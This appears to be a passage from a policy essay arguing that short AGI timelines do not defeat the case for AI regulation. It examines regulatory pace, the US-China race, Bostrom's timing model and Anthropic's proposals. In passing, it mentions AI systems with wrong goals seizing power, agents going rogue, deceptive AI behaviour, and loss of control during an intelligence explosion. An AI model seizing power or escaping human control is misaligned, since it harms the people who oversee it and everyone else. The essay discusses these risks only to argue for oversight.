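The American order was the fastest, partly because it required so little. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. It also states that nothing in the section on this access authorises mandatory licensing. The clearinghouse, which coordinates the repair of software flaws, missed its deadline by 12 days, based on the date in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes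 AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House said it had finished the testing framework on time but would not say what was in it. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited sources who said the framework excluded open models and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Writing a voluntary framework in two months does not show that a government could write a binding one as fast.

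The argument that lawmaking is too slow fits Congress better than it fits any state. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft AI bill on 4 June 2026 and split it into 11 bills to get it through eight House committees. By mid-September, several had cleared one committee and none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI legislation can't be rushed (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). On 4 December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026) still described an "incremental pace of legislating" trying to catch up with AI.

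Existing law could fill some of the gap left by slow lawmaking. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common view that fast technology demands equally fast lawmaking. But without a regulator, people who are harmed have to go to court. Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that courts are also too slow for AI. The objection that new rules take too long therefore applies to lawsuits as well.

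### A worked example

A short timeline can change which rule reduces risk more, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose frontier AI carries the same risk of serious harm every year. A disclosure duty takes three months to introduce and then cuts the yearly risk by 10%. A licensing requirement takes three years to introduce and then cuts it by 40%. The government expects AGI in either two years or ten, and for now counts only the risk before AGI arrives.

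Over two years, the disclosure duty is in force for 1.75 years and removes 10% of the risk in that time. That is 0.175 years' worth of risk, or 8.75% of the two-year total. The licence does not take effect within the two years, so it removes nothing. Over ten years, disclosure removes 0.975 years' worth of risk, while the licence is in force for seven years and removes 2.8 years' worth, nearly three times as much.

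| Share of total risk removed | AGI in 2 years | AGI in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty alone | 8.75% | 9.75% |
| Licence alone | 0% | 28% |
| Both | 8.75% | 35% |

The last row is based on the licence removing 40% of the risk that remains after disclosure. On that assumption, disclosure is the better choice if AGI is less than about three years and 11 months away, and the licence is better if AGI is further off. The pace argument is correct that the licence would be useless before AGI on a two-year timeline. Its conclusion that every rule is useless is wrong, because the disclosure duty does almost as well over two years as over ten.

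The result doesn't depend much on the three-month figure, which is roughly the time between the governor signing SB 53 and the law taking effect. If the disclosure duty took a full year to take effect, as SB 53 did after it was introduced, it would still remove 5% of the risk over two years. The assumption that risk stays constant matters more. If the yearly risk doubled each year as models improved, most of it would come in the later years, and the licence would have removed more risk than disclosure after about three and a quarter years.

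The government also doesn't know when AGI will arrive. If it thinks two years and ten are equally likely, the licence would remove 1.4 years' worth of risk on average, and disclosure just under 0.6. Giving up on the licence would make sense only if the government were fairly sure of the short timeline. It could also introduce disclosure now while starting work on the licence.

### Is oversight worthless after AGI arrives?

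Like the pace argument, the calculation so far covers only the period before AGI. The argument concludes that a rule arriving after AGI would be futile, but this follows only if oversight is worth nothing once AGI exists. People rarely state that assumption, and it is hard to believe.

If Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang were right, AGI arrived in September 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect about four months later. Few people would conclude that the state no longer needs reports of dangerous incidents. Developers will keep training new models and more companies will reach AGI, so regulators would, if anything, have more to watch.

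Suppose that, in the example, AGI arrives after two years and makes each later year five times as risky. Over ten years, a licence that starts a year after AGI still removes a third of the total risk, whereas it removed none in the earlier count, which stopped when AGI arrived.

Rules that take effect after AGI arrives could be too late to matter if AGI ended a government's ability to enforce anything. An intelligence explosion of the kind I. J. Good described might, within weeks, leave people unable to control the systems or the company that owned them. A licensing requirement that took effect a year later would then be useless. But this argument assumes both that AGI will arrive soon and that it will become unstoppable almost immediately. Someone who believed that would have strong reason to want whatever rules could take effect beforehand.

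### Rules that can change

Legislators can also answer the pace argument by writing laws that officials can update without new legislation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do this partly by leaving the details to developers. In New York, a large developer writes its own safety framework, reviews it at least once a year and publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. The framework can therefore keep up with the technology, but the developer decides how demanding it is and can weaken it if the developer publishes a justification.

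An agency can also update the rules. New York's law creates an office that can adopt regulations and consider further reporting duties. Starting in January 2028, the office must report on incidents each year and recommend any changes to the law, but only legislators can make those changes. If Amodei's forecast is right, the first report could arrive after powerful AI does. The office can accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's, but must withdraw that approval if the federal standard is no longer at least roughly as strict.

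The EU legislature can authorise the Commission to amend less essential parts of a law through delegated acts. The Commission made reviewing the computing threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Yet in April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Frequent changes would also cause problems for developers, who need to know in advance which rules will apply to a model that takes months to train.

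A sunset clause sets a date on which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, which forces legislators to reconsider it. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would preempt state laws on how developers build models, but under its sunset clause the preemption would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. If AGI is two years away, the preemption would still be in force when it arrived. A safety law with a sunset clause could also expire because legislators can't agree on renewing it, as a major US surveillance law did in June 2026 after Congress repeatedly deadlocked (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

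Legislators can also grant emergency powers in advance. A student columnist in The Progressive wants them to keep legislation "on the shelf" for an AI catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act, the catastrophic-risk part of the Obernolte and Trahan package, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Even if Congress took a long time to pass such a power, an official could then use it within days.

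The government can already act quickly with the powers it has. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, a company sued, and the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by the end of the month. Amodei wants any power to block a model limited to four named risks, with protection against political favouritism, and those limits are easier to agree on before an emergency.

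## Would oversight lose a race to AGI?

People who make the race argument worry that China could reach AGI first if American rules slow American developers while Chinese developers carry on at full speed. This concern depends on the rules arriving in time and working, whereas people who make the pace argument expect rules to come too late to matter.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the case for treating AGI as a race in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31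 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles. If AI improved itself quickly enough, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The winner might also stay in power permanently, since a dictator with an obedient robot army would not have to fear a coup.

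Aschenbrenner did not expect America to win by default. In the decade before he wrote, China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought Chinese spies could easily steal American algorithms, or even a finished model. He thought China could then get through the last stage faster if it was less cautious, and that both sensible precautions and "unreasonable regulation and delay" might hold America back.

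The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also wanted a race. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI and data-centre companies and top priority for their supplies. All 12 commissioners approved the report. A freelance journalist objected in the Obsolete Newsletter that the recommendation rested on "threadbare evidence". The Commission did not ask for lighter oversight in this recommendation, though Axios (2025) noted that the Trump administration and Congress did not intend to regulate AI much.

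Others, including OpenAI in its letter to the White House, drew the conclusion about regulation. In its strongest form, the argument is that AGI is near, that whoever reaches it first gains a lasting advantage, and that oversight slows the country that adopts it more than it slows the rival. Oversight would therefore give the rival that advantage.

### Why a short timeline matters

Suppose America leads by six months and a new rule delays its developers once, by three months, halving their lead. They have plenty of time to make up the loss if AGI is 20 years away, but may not if it is only a year away.

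Slowing down loses the race only if the delay is longer than the lead. In an essay on slowing AI development, which Zilan Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

Some rules slow research slightly but permanently instead of delaying it once, and these matter less if AGI is near. A rule that made all American AI research 5% slower would delay AGI by a little over a month if it were two years away, but by more than a year if it were 20 years away. Lehane and Altman complained about the burden of complying with 50 sets of state rules. That burden slows research permanently, so it should worry them less the nearer they think AGI is.

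### Does a lead last?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions all hold: a lead gained through speed lasts, oversight slows developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first makes a country safer even after counting the dangers of lightly governed AI.

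Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead comes mainly from benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the gap shrank from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. These gaps narrowed even though America had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and nearly 12 times as much private investment. Abiri attributes this to how easily AI spreads. The cost of running models fell 280-fold in two years, many developers publish their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers.

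The gap between US and Chinese models has since widened and narrowed again. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the gap at a record low of 3% in October on the LiveBench benchmark. Less than two months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might be falling as much as nine months behind.

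| Date | Measure | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Chatbot Arena | 9.3% | Abiri |
| February 2025 | Chatbot Arena | 1.7% | Abiri |
| Early 2026 | LiveBench | 15% | The Business Times |
| May 2026 | LiveBench | About 9% | The Business Times |
| October 2026 | LiveBench | 3% | The Business Times |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 65 points to 47 | Ahmed |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate of the time lag | 6 to 7 months | Ahmed |

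The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. The best models score above 80 out of 100 on LiveBench, which leaves little room for a much better model to stand out. The date of the comparison matters too. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, after American companies released newer models. Because the race argument is about time, an estimate in months is more useful than a percentage. The late-2026 estimates run from six to nine months.

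These figures only partly support Abiri. Within a year, Chinese developers match most of what American companies release, so few abilities stay exclusive for long. But by then the American companies have advanced further, and Qian writes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind. If reaching AGI first is what matters, America has been in the better position all along.

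If the loser can catch up within a year, it matters little whether America or China reaches AGI first. The race argument holds only if there is reason to think that the lead from reaching AGI first will last longer than earlier leads did.

### How much does oversight slow developers down?

Most of Abiri's evidence that oversight need not slow developers comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" where firms test new products under supervision, and the sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

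Neither example settles the question for AI. The sandbox was faster than the regulator's usual procedure, but not necessarily faster than having no procedure. A drug review of 9.9 months is quick for medicine but longer than America's lead in AI. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

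China's own rules are better evidence, because they show that America's rival also regulates its AI developers. Since 2023, China has required security assessments for generative AI services, and Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. The rules are strict about political content and may do less about cyberattacks or weapons, but developers still have to spend time complying.

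A rule's effect on a race to AGI also depends on whether it delays a model's release or its development. While a regulator tests a finished model, the developer can use that model internally and start training the next one. A mandatory test before release would reduce a company's sales, but it might slow its progress toward AGI very little. Disclosure duties such as those in SB 53 mainly take up staff time.

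The race argument is much stronger against a pause, or a licence to begin training, because these stop the work itself. One three-month wait would still leave America ahead, but the same wait for every new generation of models could use up the lead in two or three generations.

Some oversight could protect the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies are generally thought to be at security level two or three, on a scale where level five means withstanding the most capable state attackers. A binding security standard might slow companies slightly, but theft can erase a six-month lead in a day. Aschenbrenner himself considers securing the laboratories the most urgent task.

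### Is it safe to win?

Abiri also disputes a third assumption, that winning the race makes a country safer. The article argues that deregulation removes checks against AI-made disinformation now, help with biological weapons within a few years, and later AGI that nobody can withdraw once it is released. Abiri thinks the case for oversight is the same whether AGI arrives in five years, fifty years or never. That conclusion is hasty, because a delay that is harmless over fifty years could decide a race that ends in one year.

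Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first grant four premises of the race argument: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it gives a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough power to dominate the world), a country's security depends on who gains this advantage, and a rival is racing or likely to. They argue that racing would still be against the interests of the likely winner.

They begin by listing ways AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI with the wrong goals might seize power, or people might misuse an obedient one. A country that feared losing might start a preventive war. Rapid disruption could make institutions collapse, or people could gradually hand over control until they could not take it back. Technical work on making AI act as its developers intend addresses only the first of these dangers, and haste makes all of them more likely. Aschenbrenner expects AI that can find nuclear submarines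 to help the winner, but it would also give every nuclear power reason to fear a first strike and to react to ambiguous warnings.

Many of the remedies are social, such as treaties, laws and ways to keep AGI away from criminals, and faster AI does little to speed them up. Technical safety research also depends on developers being able to stop, because finding out that a model is dangerous is of little use if competition keeps them from holding it back. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it.

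Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how much a country would gain by winning the race. An AI that is slightly ahead may not let its owner dominate anyone, and a country that saw itself losing could steal the leading model or attack the data centres running it.

They use this to assign payoffs to a country choosing whether to race. They intend the numbers only as rankings, with higher numbers better.

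| What the payoffs take into account | Neither races | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Plus the risks of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Plus doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Plus the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, racing is better whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Both countries would still prefer that neither raced, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Adding the risks makes a two-sided race worse, but racing is still the best choice because 1 beats 0. Doubts about the prize make racing alone no better than joint restraint, but racing is still never the worse choice. Holding back is better only in the last row, and only if the rival is likely enough to hold back too. Taken at face value, the numbers in that row mean a chance of more than one in three.

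The case against racing therefore depends heavily on cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race a rival that is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic because they saw no AGI race under way in 2025. They also warn that a country that starts racing may cause its rival to race too. They add that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, the payoff when both race should be below zero, and restraint would be best in the last row whatever the rival did.

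### Could a small lead become a large one?

Past leads faded while people were doing most of the AI research, but recursive self-improvement could end that pattern. If Chinese developers stay exactly six months behind and AI's capability, measured on some scale, doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as theirs. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable. China would still be six months behind, but it might be unable to defend itself.

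The example uses invented numbers and assumes that progress becomes twelve times faster, whereas METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had only doubled. But the reasoning is sound, and it shows why evidence from 2024 may not carry over.

Catching up could also become harder. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. This requires access to the other model, so a company that used its best system only to build the next one would give competitors no outputs to train on, although they could still try to steal the system.

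Abiri replies that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology benefited the countries that followed them. The comparison doesn't help much, because none of those technologies could design its own successor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether self-improvement would produce a large lead, since each round might bring smaller gains than the last.

They also have a better reply, which accepts that an intelligence explosion is likely. A country has a decisive advantage only if somebody in it still controls the AI. When systems improve very fast, people have less time to check each one before it builds the next. A fast enough explosion could therefore give a country an enormous lead over China and also make it lose control of its AI, in which case the lead would not help it.

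Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He expects extreme safety risks during an intelligence explosion and thinks developers may have to delay for six months partway through. He therefore wants America to have a lead of about two years, so that it could use some of that time for safety. A two-month lead, he writes, would leave it no margin. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, concludes that research on deceptive behaviour by AI has weakened his case for optimism about safety.

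America's estimated lead of six to nine months would cover one such delay, with little or nothing to spare. This supports Aschenbrenner's wish for a longer lead, but it is a poor argument for leaving developers alone, because somebody has to decide when to stop and then make every American company comply, and a company close to winning has a strong reason to carry on.

America might also never use its lead to take safety measures. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Under that rule, America could always postpone safety measures until it was further ahead.

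### Will a rival cooperate?

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because a government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean losing permanently. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so cheating could not overturn the balance. A secret crash programme to build AGI, however, might give one side a decisive advantage, he says.

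Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that Cold War rivals did cooperate, and that countries can check whether others are keeping an agreement. Training a frontier model may continue to require huge data centres, which are relatively easy to monitor. They admit that more efficient algorithms could make monitoring harder and that few concrete proposals exist for punishing countries that break an agreement. They also consider deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence. Deterrence might give countries more time, but it could also lead to war, and they are unsure whether it is worth pursuing.

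The US-China talks of autumn 2026 provide a limited test. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed the danger of AI agents going rogue and of non-state groups using AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. By early October, the United States was planning to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026).

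The talks are evidence against the claim that the US and China will not cooperate on AI at all. They are weaker evidence about whether either would agree to slow down, because a government can warn its rival about an accident and keep racing. Trump said in late September that he did not want an AI safety deal with China, and Bessent said, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese." Both statements came from Washington, so they are not evidence that China would refuse a deal.

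Some of the race is between American companies. In the same month as the talks, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for the industry to slow work on its most advanced models. When an interviewer asked about executives who wanted regulation, Bessent replied, "Well, then they should slow down." But a company that slowed down alone could fall behind its American competitors long before it fell behind China. A rule that applied to all the American companies would remove that problem, and America's lead over China leaves some room for such a rule.

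## What could be lost by regulating before AGI arrives?

Even a country with no rivals could lose something by regulating AI too early. If AGI would soon cure diseases and raise incomes, people would die in every month of delay whom it could have saved. And if nobody yet knows what AGI will be like, rules written today may miss its dangers and burden harmless work.

### Lives lost to delay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the first argument in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by stopping the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). He also wrote that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what humans and machines could achieve together (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023).

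A second Fortune article (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and also asked about the lives AI might end. The second question is harder for Andreessen to answer, because he counts the people AI would save by arriving sooner but not those it might kill by arriving less tested. His phrase "any deceleration" also covers both a month of safety tests and a permanent ban.

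The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who became known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, tries to count both the lives that could be lost by building superintelligence and those that could be lost by delaying it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about five million a month. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, which might kill a patient who would otherwise die of the disease.

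In his first calculation, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would cut everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, people can expect 1,400 × (1 − x) years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

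This compares launching now with never launching, and most proposals for oversight ask for neither. Bostrom therefore also works out how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk over time. The best wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

Here p is the chance that a launch today causes catastrophe, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. The yearly chance of dying is m before the launch (1 in 40) and n after a successful one (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best wait is eight months. The table gives more results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

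| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Whether waiting makes sense depends heavily on how fast safety research progresses. If the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk starts above about 19%, but if it falls by half each year, a starting risk of 3.4% is enough to justify waiting.

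### What a test would have to achieve

In August 2026 David Sacks attacked the idea of a federal AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

Bostrom's figures suggest how much such a queue would have to reduce risk to justify the delay if the model waiting in it were a superintelligence. If launching the model had a 10% chance of killing everyone, a three-month wait would have to lower that chance to about 9.4% to be worthwhile, and a one-year wait to about 7.8%. A moderately useful test could achieve this, but a queue in which nobody examines the model would not.

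Holding back one of today's models delays only what that model can do. Fortune reported that during the same dispute, Amodei conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Briefly delaying a current model would therefore lead to far fewer deaths than Bostrom's figures for superintelligence suggest.

Bostrom's model also separates the years before AGI is available from the pause between that point and its launch, which is directly relevant to short timelines. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. In the scenarios below, the risk falls by 5% a year before AGI, at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months afterwards, and then more and more slowly.

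| AGI becomes available | Best pause at 5% initial risk | At 20% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |

In Bostrom's model, the best pause before launch generally gets longer as AGI gets nearer, because less safety research has been done by the time it arrives. By this reasoning, people who expect AGI soonest should want the longest pause. But Bostrom also finds that it would often be best to reach AGI sooner than planned and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His model therefore supports having the power to hold back a finished system, but counts against rules that slow the research leading to it.

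Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model, so the launch date depends on their results. This improves the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, sometimes because good results allow an earlier launch. He warns that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on them. A company in a close race may not be willing and able to do so. That is a reason to make the tests binding, although Bostrom does not draw that conclusion. He says his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself.

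### Assumptions that reverse the answer

Bostrom's tolerance for risk comes mostly from the 1,400-year life expectancy he assumes. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk in his first calculation would fall from 97% to 33%. His results also depend on how much people value the distant future. If they care 3% less about each successive year, and safety research achieves nothing, a 50% risk goes from being worth taking immediately to never being worth taking.

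People would also lose less by waiting for AGI if medicine advanced without it. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ordinary research will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then be best to wait 50 years for AGI, since most people could expect to live that long.

The most important assumption in Bostrom's model is that only people alive today count. Suppose dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, and launching superintelligence now has a 10% chance. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait a year if that lowers the AI risk by at least a tenth of a percentage point. In Bostrom's model, the wait has to lower it by 2.2 points, because about 2.5% of the people he counts die during that year. A one-year safety programme that lowered the risk by one point would therefore improve humanity's chance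 of survival but wouldn't justify the delay in his model.

Accepting some risk can still be rational in models that count humanity's future. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". But a few percent is far below 97%, and Binder worried that people who cared mainly about their own survival would accept much higher risks.

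In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that most people do not have the preferences Bostrom attributes to them. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

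Häggström is right that a life-expectancy calculation does not give a company permission to risk other people's lives. But delaying the launch is also a decision that some people make for others. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and many of them would die during a long delay. That is a reason to let the public decide, and companies can hardly claim to represent the public if no outside body can stop them.

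Amodei would also reduce the harm from delay by combining strict rules for AI itself with lighter ones for the medicines it helps to discover. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests. If AI produces as many good drugs as he expects, shortening the approval process by a year could more than make up for a three-month delay to test the AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, thinks the proposal is too timid and would let people bypass the drug regulator altogether.

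### Writing rules for something nobody has seen

The second argument for restraint is that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits, so their rules can be burdensome and still fail to prevent harm. Amodei makes this argument by applying the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among the people who do the work, so no central authority can collect it all.

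New technology makes this worse because of the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, argued in 1980 that a government can easily change a technology's course early on, before it knows which changes to make, but that by the time it knows, change is slow and expensive.

The policy writer Dean Ball used the first half of this dilemma against SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that AI's path was "radically uncertain" and that "public policy should react to known facts". He accepted that AI might become dangerous enough to justify the bill, perhaps within a month or in ten years. In that case, he thought, SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to deal with the danger. He therefore disagreed with the bill's supporters largely about when to act.

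Amodei has seen this problem at his own company, Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of safety rules for its models. He writes that when the company set a list of requirements in advance, the ones that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. Anthropic can rewrite its own policy, but a legislature would find it much harder to correct the same mistake in a law.

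Bostrom warns of "safety theater", in which box-ticking takes time away from work that would reduce the danger. He also thinks a pause could come too early. If an early pause seemed to achieve nothing, people would be less willing to pause later, when it might help.

These are good reasons not to write detailed technical requirements before anyone understands the risks. They are much weaker reasons to oppose rules that help a government find out what is happening, such as a duty to report incidents. The second half of Collingridge's dilemma is also a reason not to wait too long.

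### What evidence should end the waiting?

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is largely about when to stop waiting to regulate AI. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or might itself act against human interests, but did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. The company therefore favoured disclosure alone, which would give legislators the evidence to write precise rules later.

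Anthropic followed this approach in 2025. It was the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said that it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

By June 2026 Amodei thought that disclosure was no longer enough and that it was time for binding tests. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to the policy proposal published with his essay, the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Such a model can help defenders repair software but also help criminals break into hospitals or the power grid.

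This evidence would satisfy Ball's demand for known facts, but only about cyberattacks. Amodei says that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". He wants mandatory tests for both risks now, although both are forecasts. Someone who insisted on proof of each danger before requiring tests for it would require only the cyber tests.

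For biological weapons, that standard could be disastrous. Amodei notes that attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders and that an attack could do far more damage than a cyberattack. A government that waited for an actual attack would act too late. A better trigger for regulation is what a model can do in a controlled test, before anyone has misused it. But a government can use that trigger only if somebody competent runs the tests and reports the results, so at least some testing has to happen before there is evidence of danger.

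A short timeline leaves little time for the sequence Amodei describes. When he said on 11 June that disclosure was not enough, SB 53 had been in force for just over five months, and New York's version had not yet taken effect. His evidence came largely from Anthropic's own work, so the public learned of the danger mostly because the company looked for it and published what it found. Even then, Amodei worried that the first government responses were at least a year behind the technology, and new laws take time to pass.

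Waiting also doesn't guarantee that a government will leave developers alone. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came on 12 June, the day after the essay appeared, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Officials wanted Anthropic to make Fable 5's safeguards impossible to bypass before releasing the model again. Security experts said nobody could do that, according to a Wired report that Mowshowitz quotes. Officials who have to invent a standard in an emergency know no more than legislators who write one in advance, and they have less time to find out whether anyone can meet it.

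### Was the waiting a mistake?

Some critics thought Anthropic was too patient from the start. *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, a post written during the debate over SB 1047, complained that the company's policy team had asked for almost nothing beyond voluntary commitments and optional tests. It also criticised Anthropic for joining groups that opposed the bill. It argued that a responsible company should warn clearly about superintelligence and say that governments must be ready to step in quickly during an emergency.

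Anthropic "dithered" over an early version of SB 1047 and supported the bill after its sponsors took the company's comments into account, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Amodei says he had mixed feelings because he feared the bill would lock the wrong requirements into law.

That fear was reasonable for detailed safety requirements, but the critics are right about preparation. A government did not need to know which danger would come first to hire expert testers, set up secure computing facilities or decide who could act in an emergency. Anthropic asked the White House for some of this in March 2025 but still made mandatory tests conditional on further evidence.

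Other critics think Amodei is still holding back. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the June essay had only one throwaway line about losing control of AI. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that company leaders who believe AI is dangerous should visibly act like it. Mowshowitz himself objects that Anthropic's proposal ignores models a company uses internally. If AI systems begin to build their successors, a company may be using dangerous ones internally long before it applies to release them, and a test at release would come too late.

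## Why would a short timeline call for stronger oversight?

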